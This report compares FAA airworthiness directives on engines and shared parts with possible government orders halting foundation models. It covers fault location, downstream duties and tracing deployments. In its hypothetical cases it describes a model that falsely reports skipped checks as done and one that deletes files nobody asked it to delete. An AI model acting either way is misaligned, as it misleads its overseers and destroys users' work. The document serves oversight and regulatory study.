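# Airworthiness directives on engines and shared aircraft parts as a model for halting foundation models

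## How a directive can target a part, and how a foundation model resembles one

An airworthiness directive is a legally binding rule that requires correcting an unsafe condition in an aircraft or its equipment, or that limits or stops its use. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these rules, which can require anything from a routine inspection to the grounding of a whole fleet. Many directives concern an engine or a piece of equipment rather than one type of aircraft. Such a directive applies to every aircraft type that carries the item and every operator that flies one.

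A foundation model, a general AI model on which companies build many products, holds a similar position in software. If a government ordered one out of service because of a fault, the products built on it would stop or work less well, however good their own code was. Aviation authorities have long experience with such orders, from locating the fault to lifting the restriction once someone has fixed it, while AI regulators have very little. How much of the aviation procedure would work for AI depends on details of both fields, starting with the regulation that makes directives binding.

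### What part 39 allows

That regulation is part 39 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In the eCFR, the US government's online version of the code, *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002) permits directives on four kinds of product: aircraft, aircraft engines, propellers and appliances. An appliance is equipment that is not part of the airframe, engine or propeller, such as a seat or a radio altimeter.

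Before the FAA issues a directive, Section 39.5 requires it to find that "an unsafe condition exists in the product" and that the condition is "likely to exist or develop" in other products built to the same type design. A type design is the set of approved drawings, specifications and limits that defines a certificated aviation product, so the law treats two engines of the same type design as copies of the same engine.

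The requirement about other products distinguishes a directive from a repair order. An owner and a mechanic can deal with a single cracked propeller. But if the crack comes from how the manufacturer designed or made it, other propellers probably have the same crack or will develop it, and the FAA can act on all of them before they fail. The agency is then using a few known cases to predict the condition of many propellers.

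Directives can order inspections, impose conditions and limitations, and require any other action needed to resolve the unsafe condition. Part 39 has no separate section on grounding, but the FAA grounds aircraft by requiring that an action be completed before the next flight.

Whoever operates the product must comply with the directive, and under section 39.9 each flight or use without the required action is a new violation. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the manufacturer that holds the design approval must report failures and defects to the agency, develop a design change that corrects the unsafe condition, and build the correction into future production. The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive for comment before finalizing it, but it can skip that step when the danger is imminent.

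### A sound aircraft with a faulty engine

An August 2026 directive shows how this works for an engine. Lycoming Engines builds piston engines for light aircraft. One of its suppliers changed how it machined a piston pin, the part that joins a piston to its connecting rod, and some pins came out with microcracks and impurities in the metal. When such a pin breaks, debris circulates in the oil and can damage bearings and block lubrication passages. Lycoming reported metal particles in engine oil and two engine failures.

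The FAA concluded from those reports that other engines of the same type design were likely to have the fault. Its *Airworthiness Directives; Lycoming Engines* (2026) covers an estimated 957 engines on US-registered airplanes, at a cost of about $2,370 each. The directive's applicability statement, which defines the products it covers, lists engine models and then narrows the group by engine serial number and by the pin's part number and production date (January 2021 to December 2025). An owner who cannot establish the date must treat the pin as faulty.

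No aircraft model appears in that paragraph. *FAA Issues Emergency Airworthiness Directive Covering 957 Lycoming Engines* (2026), from the aviation site Avi-Go, lists the Cessna 152, 182 and 206, two Piper models and the Britten-Norman Islander among the airplanes that use these engine families. These airplanes differ in size, age and maker, but the directive treats them alike because the fault is in the engine.

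The tightest deadline applies to engines on a particular list that have run more than 150 hours since the pins were installed. Their owners must change the oil and check the filter and screens for metal before flying again. If there is metal, the pin must also come out before the next flight. The airplane stays on the ground until this is done, even if the rest of it is in perfect order. Airlines that fly Pratt & Whitney engines have had airplanes grounded in the same way on a far larger scale.

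Because a piston pin is not one of the four products in part 39, the FAA addressed it through a directive on the engine. The FAA also banned installing affected pins on any engine. In this report, *component directive*, an unofficial term, means any directive aimed at an engine, propeller, appliance or shared part instead of one aircraft type.

### From the model's developer to the user

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines foundation models as models trained on broad data that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A downstream product is any product or service that depends on a foundation model someone else made. Some downstream companies fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, while others use it unchanged.

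Several companies usually stand between the model and the person using it. An office worker who asks a records program to summarize a file may be relying on a model that one company trained, a second company runs in its data center, and a third company's software calls over the internet. The worker may know only the name of the program. Other intermediaries supply data or tools. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who holds a stake in AI supply chains, points out that applications built around one model's quirks can be costly to move to another. A product can have a fallback model that it switches to when its main model becomes unavailable, but the switch may cause problems.

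Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, describe the supply chain as a network in which one company often has several roles, such as training models and selling cloud computing to rival developers. They started from 36 model providers, collected more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organizations. Even a modest flaw can spread widely through such a network. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that a few general-purpose models already reached many millions of users, so a harmful system could quickly have a global effect.

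Whether anyone can withdraw a model depends on how it reaches its users. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and users send it requests over a network. The host can limit use, change the safeguards, cut off a customer or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that once someone downloads a copy, the developer loses all of these controls over it.

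Open-weight models spread through downloads. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and they determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without asking its developer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the copies cannot all be rolled back after release. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model from their pages, which makes it harder to find and deters casual users, but copies already on other machines still work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that these models are often modified and redistributed many times, across several jurisdictions, and that their spread is hard to track.

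Some models fall under both descriptions. A cloud company can host an open-weight model for paying customers, and an order could end that service at once while leaving every downloaded copy untouched. Open-weight models are a significant category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that they were less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks.

### One shared item, many products

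An order against a foundation model would resemble a component directive. In each case, one maker supplies an item that sits inside many products, and many operators run those products. The model corresponds to the engine, the application to the airframe, and the business that runs the application to the airline. A fault in the shared item can affect all of the products, so an authority can act on the item without first examining each product. The comparison is an inference from the structure of the two industries, and neither the FAA nor any AI regulator has adopted it.

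It also differs from the most common aviation comparison in AI policy, which treats the model as the whole aircraft. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a regulator like the FAA. He wrote that frontier models should go through testing "like airplanes" and that the government should be able to have their release "blocked or reversed" if they fail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with a plan from OpenAI under which the evaluator cannot block a deployment. Blocking a release is like keeping a new aircraft from flying, but reversing one is more like withdrawing an engine from aircraft already in service. Amodei's section on regulation does not discuss what should happen to products built on a model whose release is reversed.

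Companies have already withdrawn AI services. In November 2022 Meta took down Galactica, a language model for scientists, three days after launch, when users found that it made up papers. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority, and restored it after meeting the authority's demands. Customers have nothing to send back, so recalling such a service means stopping its use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act directs authorities to take measures such as market recall after serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, but leaves comparable action against the most powerful general-purpose models to the European Commission's discretion.

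*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes an incident response plan for frontier models that covers preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery, and includes emergency shutdown as a possible response. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws lessons from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. It warns that a model that many applications depend on could be a single point of failure, and recommends that the law compel developers, deployers and hosting providers to restrict, suspend or retire a model when serious problems arise.

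Williams and colleagues do draw on aviation, but on the approvals that companies need before they modify a certified aircraft. They focus on downstream developers who modify a model and leave out companies that use one unmodified, although an order against the model would stop those companies' products too. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models in use, finds aviation most informative on incident reporting. No published proposal seems to use the airworthiness directive itself to work out how an order against a shared model should treat everything that depends on it.

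### Where the comparison may fail

The FAA must approve an engine's type design before the engine enters service, and a later directive relies on that approval to define which engines count as the same and what condition they should return to. Foundation models have no approved type design, so a regulator would have to decide whether an order against a model covers one exact set of weights, every version sold under the same name, or also the copies that customers have fine-tuned.

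Under Part 39, a directive still applies to a modified product, and an owner who thinks the modification has removed the danger must show this and get the FAA's approval. That rule might carry over to AI, but it would be harder to apply. A modification can remove a model's safeguards or give it new abilities, as Williams and colleagues stress, and the regulator would have no approved original to compare the modified model with.

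No one keeps a register of where foundation models are installed. The FAA can send an emergency directive directly to registered aircraft owners and operators, but a model's developer knows its own customers and may not know who their customers are. Cen and colleagues compiled the largest map they could from public documents and still describe it as incomplete, because private deals leave no public trace. Technical records do not supply the missing information. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) finds that current software records only part of the lineage connecting models to the data and earlier models they were built from.

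Enforcement differs even more. The FAA cannot stop an engine itself, so a directive works only through the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. A company that hosts a model can shut it off directly. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order went to one company, not to each business that used the models. Such an order is much stronger than a directive but also cruder, because a hosted model can disappear in the middle of a task, whereas an aircraft normally lands before its grounding begins. With downloaded open-weight models, the regulator depends on each operator to comply, as the FAA does, but lacks the FAA's list of operators.

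Finally, every exact copy of a set of weights has the same flaws from its first day, and none of them wears out. Engines vary more. The Lycoming fault affected pins from one production period, and the FAA could give engines with fewer hours on those pins more time. The finding that other units probably share a fault, which takes engineering judgment in aviation, is therefore nearly automatic for copies of a model. But the regulator loses a convenient remedy, since no good copy of the same model exists to replace a bad one. It is harder to determine whether the shared flaw makes a particular product dangerous, because that depends on what the product allows the model to do.

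## Deciding whether the part or its installation is at fault

Before the FAA writes a directive, it must decide which product the directive should cover. Suppose an oven in an aircraft galley catches fire. If the oven's design is to blame, every aircraft that carries the oven is at risk. If a contractor wired it badly, the same oven may be safe in another aircraft. An AI regulator would face a similar decision about a harmful product built on a foundation model. An order against the model would stop many sound products if the fault lay in one company's software. But if the model were at fault, an order against that one product would leave others with the same fault running.

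### How the FAA chooses a target

Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual*, the agency issues a directive against an appliance when the unsafe condition exists in the appliance itself, for example because it starts a fire or directly injures an occupant. When the condition results from the appliance's installation on an aircraft, engine or propeller, the agency issues the directive against that product instead.

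The directive's heading then names the company that holds the design approval for an appliance, or the type certificate (the FAA's approval of the type design) for an aircraft. If the condition affects aircraft from many manufacturers, the FAA can write "Various Airplanes" or "Various Helicopters" instead.

Many aircraft also have parts that their manufacturer did not design. A supplemental type certificate approves a modification to an existing type, such as the winglets that Aviation Partners Boeing offers for some Boeing models. A parts manufacturer approval lets a company make parts for someone else's aircraft. When such a modification or part is unsafe, the directive still names the aircraft's type certificate holder in its heading. In one of the FAA's examples, the company NORDAM makes a passenger window under a parts manufacturer approval, and the directive applies to the Embraer airplanes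 that have the window. Being named in the heading therefore does not mean that the certificate holder is at fault. The FAA presumably uses that name because owners are more likely to know what aircraft they have than who designed every part of it.

A directive can target an appliance even when nothing in it has broken. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Aerospace & Defense Oxygen Systems SaS*, from December 2025, covers all aircraft that carry certain portable breathing equipment. It requires revised procedures for putting the equipment on, because people had been using it incorrectly. The same mistake could happen on any aircraft that carries the equipment, which is a good reason to write the directive against the equipment.

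The manual's instructions come from a draft of revision D, which has placeholders for dates. The FAA's *Aircraft Handbooks & Manuals* page lists only revision C, published in 2010 and changed in 2013, but the agency last updated that page in August 2023. A short FAA policy order from May 2025, *Airworthiness Directives*, has almost the same number as the draft and directs staff to use the manual, but it is a separate document and does not make the draft final. Still, the draft's list of policy changes includes no new way of choosing a target, so the rule about appliances probably describes what the FAA already does.

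### Radio altimeters and the new 5G transmitters

The choice is harder when the part and its installation haven't changed but their surroundings have. A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing radio signals between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz off the ground. In 2020 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened the band from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz to 5G networks. That leaves a gap of 220 megahertz, but the altimeter has to detect a faint echo, and a strong signal from a nearby band can mask the echo or produce a false height. Automatic landing systems use that height to time raising the nose and reducing power, and a pilot might not notice an error in time so close to the ground.

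The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2021) applied to airplanes rather than to the radio altimeters installed in them. It covered every transport and commuter category airplane with a radio altimeter, an estimated 6,834 on the US registry, and listed 19 aircraft companies as examples but no altimeter makers. The FAA did not accuse anyone of building the altimeters badly or departing from their approved design. Aviation Week's *FAA Issues Airworthiness Directives To Protect Against 5G* reported a companion directive for helicopters.

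Operators had to add new limits to their flight manuals by January 4, 2022, the day before the FAA expected the first 5G transmitters to start. The limits prohibited certain landings in poor visibility at airports where FAA notices warned of 5G signals. Changing the manual cost about $85 per airplane, but the FAA said diverted flights and other effects could add costs it could not estimate. No one had given the agency information showing that altimeters could withstand the interference, so it treated them all as vulnerable until an operator or manufacturer proved otherwise.

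The FAA did not explain its choice of target in the manual's terms, but its later answers to public comments suggest why the aircraft was a sensible target. The remedy was a ban on particular landings, and pilots are legally bound by the limits in an aircraft's flight manual, which an altimeter doesn't have. The danger also depended on more than the altimeter. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2023) explains that some altimeters could already tolerate the signals, some needed a filter between altimeter and antenna, and others needed replacing. Thales, an electronics manufacturer, argued that alerts and crew procedures could also prevent the unsafe condition on some airplanes. The FAA accepted that other solutions might exist but said it would have to evaluate them case by case.

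The FAA's response depended on its legal authority as well as on engineering. The transmitters had created the hazard, but the FAA could not enforce limits on how wireless companies used their FCC licenses. It therefore restricted the aircraft, which it did regulate, and relied on voluntary agreements with AT&T, T-Mobile, UScellular and Verizon that run until January 2028.

Incident reports did little to help the FAA find the fault. It received more than 420 reports of altimeter anomalies near 5G transmitters and closed those that had another cause or too little data. For the rest, it could say only that it could not rule out 5G. It had not collected comparable reports before the transmitters were switched on, so it could not tell whether anomalies had become more common. The FAA based the directive mainly on engineering analysis of how the signals could affect altimeters.

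The 2023 directive replaced the ban at particular airports with one that depended on the airplane. It defined a "radio altimeter tolerant" airplane as one that can withstand specified levels of interference. The FAA had first proposed to let tolerant airplanes make the restricted landings only at airports with special protection from 5G. After studying tower locations and the terrain around airports, it found less risk than it had expected and allowed these airplanes to make the landings throughout the contiguous United States. This permission depends on wireless companies keeping their signals within the agreed levels.

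Airplanes that were not tolerant fared worse. After June 30, 2023, they could not make the restricted landings at any airport in the contiguous United States, and from February 2024 airlines could not use them there at all in service under part 121, the rules for scheduled carriers. The FAA expected about 164 older airplanes to be at risk of missing that deadline. It did drop one kind of satellite-guided approach from the banned list. The remaining restrictions covered

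- instrument approaches in the special authorization Category I and II, Category II and Category III classes, which are for low visibility;
- automatic landings;
- landings in which the pilot relies on a head-up display or an enhanced vision system all the way to touchdown.

These rules covered thousands of airplanes from many companies, but the FAA can also write a directive for a single company's airplanes. In July 2023 it issued *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Canada Limited Partnership Airplanes*, which describes the same altimeter problem.

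Canada had protected its airports from 5G more strictly than the United States, but it planned to end some of those protections on July 1, 2026. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2026) extended the landing limits to Canadian airspace on the same day. Airplanes not equipped to tolerate the interference became unsafe for certain landings in Canada only because the signals there were about to get stronger. In 2023 the agency had estimated that almost 7,000 of about 8,000 US airplanes were already equipped, which left roughly 1,000. It kept that figure for the new directive because it had no firm data on later upgrades, though it expected that many of the 1,000 had received them.

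### A test for locating an AI fault

An AI regulator could adapt this reasoning, though none has adopted the test below. Investigators would start by looking for the same fault in other products built on the model, and by running the affected product on a different model to see whether the fault went away.

| Other products on the same model | Same product on another model | Likely location of the fault | Target of the order |
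|---|---|---|---|
| Fault appears | Fault disappears | The model | The model |
| No fault | Fault remains | The product's tools, permissions or safeguards | That product |
| No fault | Fault disappears | The combination, often because of fine-tuning | The fine-tuned version or that product |
| Fault appears | Fault remains | Something many products share, such as a tool or a new method of attack | The shared tool, or a class of products |

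The altimeter case resembles the last row. Many makes of airplane, with many makes of altimeter, were vulnerable to the same outside signals. In AI, someone might publish a trick that gets past the safeguards of most leading models. Withdrawing one model would do little good if its customers switched to another with the same weakness. When the US government acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, there was also a dispute over whether the fault was specific to that model.

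Investigators would then change the product one piece at a time, such as by removing a tool, narrowing a permission, restoring a missing safeguard or replacing a fine-tuned model with the original. Removing a tool can prevent harm even when the tool was not at fault. For example, a model that deletes files nobody asked it to delete will stop if it loses access to them. Giving other models the same access is a better test. If they don't delete files unasked, the fault is probably in the first model, and the file access only revealed it.

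Testing the product with a different model can also mislead investigators. A weaker model may seem safe only because it cannot do the task, and a replacement may fail because the product's instructions were written for the original model. Models also respond differently from one run to the next, so investigators need failure rates over many trials. A clean record in other products is weak evidence that the model is sound if their safeguards are catching the same error before it reaches anyone.

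The FAA's trouble with its 420 reports suggests collecting records before anything goes wrong. The EU AI Act goes some way toward this by requiring high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs, which the organizations using them must retain for at least six months (Teichmann, 2026, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*). Logs from before and after a model update could show whether failures rose after the change. But one hospital's logs will not reveal that an accounting firm has the same problem, so someone would have to compare logs across organizations.

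### Three invented faults

Suppose a model, late in long tasks, reports that it has carried out checks it skipped. An accounting program, a pharmacy's stock system and a coding tool all show the problem, and it disappears when their makers switch models. The order should then apply to the model and be addressed to its developer, which can retrain it, and to any cloud company that hosts it. If the weights are open, the order must also go to the businesses running their own copies. Products that use the model might keep operating for a while if, for example, separate software confirms each check.

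Suppose a hotel chain's booking assistant can issue refunds of any size without staff approval, and guests discover that a convincing story gets them money. The chain tries several other models, and guests get refunds from those too. Other businesses use the original model with a cap on refunds and lose very little. The order should go to the hotel chain and require a cap or human approval. If a software vendor sold the same assistant to hundreds of hotels, the order should go to the vendor and cover every hotel that uses it. Halting the model would punish companies that set it up sensibly, and the hotel chain could keep losing money with a different one.

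The third case involves a company that fine-tunes a model on veterinary records and sells the result to several makers of pet-health apps. Unlike the original, the fine-tuned version sometimes recommends lethal doses. The order should cover the fine-tuned version and be addressed to the company that made it, which knows what it changed. The apps would have to stop using that version, but products that use the original model could continue. The fine-tuning is the AI counterpart of a modification approved under a supplemental type certificate. It would help to name the original model in the order too, because an app maker may recognize only that name.

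The veterinary case could change with more evidence. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. If many companies fine-tuned the same model carefully and all got dangerous results, the common cause would be the model or its developer's fine-tuning service, so the order should go to the developer.

Part of this decision is easier in aviation because operators must comply whichever product the directive names. An AI regulator would have to choose both what to target and which company must act. Teichmann proposes dividing duties under the AI Act according to who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits and who can prevent the harm. Control and capability seem the most useful criteria for an urgent order, because the order won't improve safety if the company that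 receives it can't change anything.

### When downstream developers should carry duties

Williams and colleagues consider which downstream developers should have legal duties. They count both fine-tuning and scaffolding (software around a model that helps it carry out tasks) as modifications. The hotel chain could therefore count as a downstream developer even though it never changed the model's weights.

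Williams and colleagues propose two conditions for regulating a company that modifies another developer's model. First, the company must have made, or be sufficiently likely to have made, changes that raise an existing risk to an unacceptable level or create a new unacceptable one. Second, regulating the company as well as the original developer must meaningfully reduce the risk. Legislators could apply these conditions through a specific threshold, such as the amount of computing used for the modification, or a general one, such as whether the company has reason to believe its changes are dangerous. Williams and colleagues note that a general threshold would need fewer updates but leave companies less sure whether the rules apply to them.

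The main argument for starting with the original developer is that downstream developers are numerous, ranging from individuals to multinational companies, and many lack the information to find a fault. The number of organizations using Microsoft's service for accessing and modifying OpenAI models grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. A company that can access a model only through its developer's service may be unable to see or repair what its own fine-tuning has broken, although a company that holds the weights is often more able to.

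But original developers cannot predict every modification. Williams and colleagues warn that if only original developers have duties, a regulator may be unable to step in directly when their precautions fail. They recommend voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers, and requirements that original developers reduce the risks from modification. Governments should also be ready to impose narrow duties on downstream developers who can still raise risk to unacceptable levels.

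Their proposal concerns duties in the EU and the UK that apply before anything has gone wrong. An order issued after a fault appears needs less guesswork about the first condition, because investigators can test the modified model and compare it with the original. The second condition applies almost unchanged. In the veterinary case, an order to the fine-tuner would work. But if the fine-tuner had gone out of business, only the app makers and whoever hosted the model could stop its use, regardless of who was to blame. This is a reason to give a regulator the power to issue orders to downstream companies, even if it seldom uses it.

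### Whether a model can be unsafe without an approved design

A critic could still object to the finding that a model is unsafe. Without an approved design, a regulator might order a halt over behavior that no standard had ruled out, and the developer would not know what repair would be enough. Courts might share this concern. The FAA tells its staff that a US court can overturn a directive as arbitrary after examining whether the evidence supports the facts, whether the policy conclusions are reasonable and how well the agency explained itself.

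The FAA can find an approved design unsafe, because it does not define an unsafe condition as a departure from an approved design. Its manual directs staff to issue a directive even if the manufacturer assures them that all existing products comply, because "the unsafe design remains approved" and someone could later remove the modification. Approval helps the agency identify which products are alike, but the danger comes from what might happen in flight.

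The altimeter directives show how a regulator can act before a standard exists. In 2021 the FAA identified a harm, explained how 5G signals could cause it and prohibited the landings in which it was most likely. The directive set no numerical level of interference that an altimeter had to withstand. By 2023 the agency had worked out the figures, and it put them in a new directive without waiting for a new technical standard order, the minimum performance standard for such equipment, to be developed. Even operators whose airplanes had qualified for exceptions under the earlier directive had to submit data showing that those airplanes met the new levels, although the FAA expected them to pass.

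An AI regulator could do something similar with the model that skips checks. Its order could describe the false reports, specify a test that reproduces them, and set the failure rate below which a product may return to service. The developer would then have a definite standard to meet or challenge, even though no one had approved the rest of the model.

This answers the objection well when the harm is as plain as a false safety record or a lethal dose, but it is less convincing when the fear is that a model could help an attacker. The same ability may also help defenders, and a regulator would have to decide how much risk to accept before anyone had been hurt. The FAA could argue about altimeters without first settling that kind of question because everyone agrees that an airplane must land safely. An approved design would help an AI regulator only if whoever approved it had already decided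 how much risk was acceptable.

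## Tracing every product that contains the part

The FAA can issue a directive for a part without knowing which aircraft carry it. The agency registers aircraft, but it doesn't track every seat, crankshaft and bolt in them, and mechanics move parts from one aircraft to another. A component directive describes the part, and owners have to check whether their aircraft have it. This works as long as their records are accurate. An AI regulator would find this harder, because companies that build on foundation models have no general duty to keep such records.

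### Wording that covers unlisted aircraft

The FAA's manual gives the example of cabin attendant seats made by Sicma Aero Seat. The applicability statement covers two types of seat, whatever their part and serial numbers, and describes them as "installed on, but not limited to" Airbus A319, A320 and A321 airplanes. Naming the Airbus models alerts the owners most likely to have the seats, but the owner of any other airplane with the same seats must also comply, even if the FAA didn't know they were installed on it.

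Engines and propellers stay covered in a similar way. Many aircraft without a US type certificate, such as home-built ones, use certificated engines. FAA staff must not exclude an engine from a directive just because it might be on such an aircraft, and they don't name those aircraft in the applicability statement. They also list military engines when the fault affects a civil version.

The FAA can also narrow the statement by serial number, as it did for Lycoming's engines. If the manufacturer is still making the product, an FAA engineer asks when production will end or when an improved design will remove the fault. The range of serial numbers can then include units not yet built.

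### What an owner has to search

An owner who looks up only the airplane's name will miss directives on its engine. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (AD)*, owners have to search for directives on the aircraft, engine, propeller and any installed appliance. If a model comes in several series, they must check both the model and the series. Section 91.403 of title 14 makes the owner or operator responsible for keeping the aircraft in compliance. Not knowing about a directive is a weak excuse, since US law generally assumes that the public knows about a rule once it appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

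Section 91.417, quoted in Hertzler's *The Anatomy of an AD* (2004), requires the owner to record each applicable directive's number and revision date and how the aircraft came into compliance. If the directive requires repeated inspections, the owner must also record the time and date the next one is due. These requirements cover the airframe, engines, propellers and appliances. Hertzler, whose company tracked compliance for aircraft operators, warned that appliance directives are just as mandatory as the others but usually harder to match to an aircraft.

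Maintenance records can also help find parts that a list of factory serial numbers would miss. Hertzler describes a directive on Beech airplanes, in which foam inside the ailerons could make them flutter. The FAA listed certain airplanes by serial number and required their owners to inspect the ailerons. Because an older airplane could have acquired the fault during a repair, owners of the other airplanes in the same series had to check their records for ailerons replaced since January 1, 1985, and inspect any they found.

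### Continental's crankshafts

In February 2023 the FAA had to find a small number of faulty crankshafts among a very large family of engines. The piston engine maker Continental Aerospace Technologies had discovered an assembly error in the rings that hold counterweights on the crankshaft. Two engines had seized on the ground and another had lost oil pressure in flight. Three weeks after the FAA issued its first directive, *Airworthiness Directives; Continental Aerospace Technologies, Inc., Reciprocating Engines* (2023) replaced it.

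The new directive's applicability statement lists about 150 engine models and no aircraft. The magazine Flying named the Cirrus SR22 and the Beechcraft Baron and Bonanza among the airplanes the directive affected. Most owners of these airplanes needed only to check some numbers. The directive grounded an airplane until it was inspected only if its engine had a crankshaft on Continental's lists.

An owner could hear about the problem from Continental's service bulletin or from a notice on the FAA's safety website, the FAA's *Revision*, as well as by searching for directives on the engine. The next steps were to

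- find the engine's model in the directive;
- look for the crankshaft's serial number in the first appendix of the service bulletin, which lists engines together with the crankshafts installed in them;
- check the maintenance records for a crankshaft that someone had repaired or installed since June 1, 2021, and compare its part and serial numbers with the second appendix.

As with the Beech ailerons, the last step could catch an old engine with a new crankshaft. The FAA also prohibited anyone from installing a listed crankshaft in any engine without first inspecting the crankshaft. Owners didn't have to inspect their spares until they wanted to install them.

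Several people asked the FAA to print the serial numbers or other identifying details in the directive. It declined because Continental's bulletin already contained the lists, and the bulletin was legally part of the directive. But keeping the information in two places had already caused a mistake. Continental had accidentally left six engine models off the bulletin's list of affected models, although their crankshafts appeared in its appendices. The FAA's first directive omitted the same six. Operators noticed, and the replacement directive added them. For three weeks, the directive did not require owners of those engines to inspect their crankshafts, even if the crankshafts were on the list.

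The FAA did not need an exact count to act. Continental reported 2,211 affected crankshafts, and the agency estimated that 1,659 were on US-registered aircraft. Flying gives the figures for the first directive as 2,176 and 1,632. The US share is almost exactly three quarters both times, so the FAA probably applied a standard proportion instead of counting installations. An estimate was good enough for projecting costs, and owners identified the affected engines.

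### AOG Technics and the forged certificates

Continental could list the crankshafts it had made. From January 2019 to July 2023, a British parts trader called AOG Technics sold more than 60,000 engine parts, each with a forged release certificate, the document certifying that a part is airworthy. Most of the parts were for the CFM56, an engine used on Airbus A320-family and Boeing 737 airplanes. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*, AOG's director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, doctored genuine certificates on his home computer and invented employees to sign documents.

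The scheme ended in 2023 after an airline asked Safran, the French company that owns the engine maker CFM with GE, whether one of AOG's parts was authentic. Safran recognized its certificate as fake and alerted the authorities.

At the time, regulators had no list of serial numbers to publish. *Aircraft Parts Distributed by AOG Technics*, a notice from the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists the affected part and serial numbers only as "Multiple." The agency asked owners, maintenance companies and distributors to search their records for anything they had obtained from AOG, directly or through someone else. For each part, they were to ask the organization named on the certificate whether it had issued that certificate. If it had not, they should quarantine the part, or replace it if it was already in an engine.

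Many of the parts were hard to trace even with honest paperwork. FlightGlobal reported that they were mainly bolts, nuts, washers, dampers and seals without individual serial numbers. CFM checked all 587 of its outside suppliers and found four instances in which AOG parts had entered its own facilities. Fortune (2023) reported in September that Safran could not say how large the problem was. Safran's chief executive, Olivier Andries, described the parts business as an "open market."

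AOG's own records helped CFM trace the parts. After a UK court set a deadline for AOG to hand over information, CFM counted 126 engines with AOG parts, 110 of them outside CFM's own network of repair shops. Three weeks later, Rajesh Kumar Singh of Reuters reported that the count had reached 145 and that CFM had found 180 falsified documents covering 124 part numbers. More than half of the engines were already out of service. The 145 engines made up less than 1% of the 22,600 CFM56 engines in use, but airlines and manufacturers lost an estimated £39.3 million. Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025, and on February 23, 2026, Southwark Crown Court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison.

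The engine count doesn't account for all 60,000 parts. One engine can take many bolts and washers, and some parts may never have left a warehouse, but the search may have missed others. Investigators made the most progress when they could compare the seller's records with the buyers'. An AI regulator would also want records from both sides of each transaction, so that it could catch a missing or false entry on one side by checking the other.

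### Who knows where a hosted model is used

The developer of a hosted model has better information than Continental had. Customers' software usually sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the host bills them to an account. The account shows who pays and which model they use, but it may not show what they use it for. A bank could run a customer chatbot, a fraud detector and an internal search tool through one account, and a notice sent to its billing department might never reach the people responsible for the fraud detector.

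When a cloud company resells the model, it has the customer accounts, and the developer may see little more than total use. Another intermediary is the model router, a service that forwards each request to one of several models, often based on price or availability. The developer may see the router as one large customer, and even the company behind the product may not know which model answered a particular request unless the router reports it.

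A product might not call its fallback model for months, so a search of last week's traffic could miss it. An order halting the fallback model could then leave the product with nothing to switch to the next time its main model fails. Developers also sometimes offer a model name that always points to the latest version, so a customer's settings may not show which version was running on the day of an accident.

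A host can cut off a model without tracing the products that use it. Tracing still matters for warning a hospital before its software stops, and for finding out who has already relied on faulty output. A regulator could require the developer to notify its direct customers and each reseller or router to notify its own, with a deadline for every step. No company would need to know the whole chain or reveal its customer list to competitors. But one slow or careless reseller could leave thousands of products without a warning.

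### What AI bills of materials record

An AI bill of materials could supply the missing records. It is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, licenses and other components in an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies use to check whether their programs contain a component with a newly discovered security flaw. A company could use the list to check whether its product relies on a halted model, much as an aircraft owner checks whether a directive covers the aircraft's engine.

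In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) issued its first guidance on what these lists should contain, which supplements the existing requirements for ordinary software. OffSeq's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance* summarizes the seven groups of information: details of the list itself, models, datasets, infrastructure, security controls, properties of the system and performance measures. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the guidance is voluntary.

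The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) recommends that organizations produce lists of their software's components and request them from suppliers. The guidance covers AI software and software that customers use as an online service, so a company that reaches its model over a network has less reason to leave the model off its list.

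Existing documentation would fill only part of such a list. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. They scored each bill for completeness with an automatic tool. The average score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was below 69. About 39% of the bills named a dataset, and only 211 contained a meaningful description of the model.

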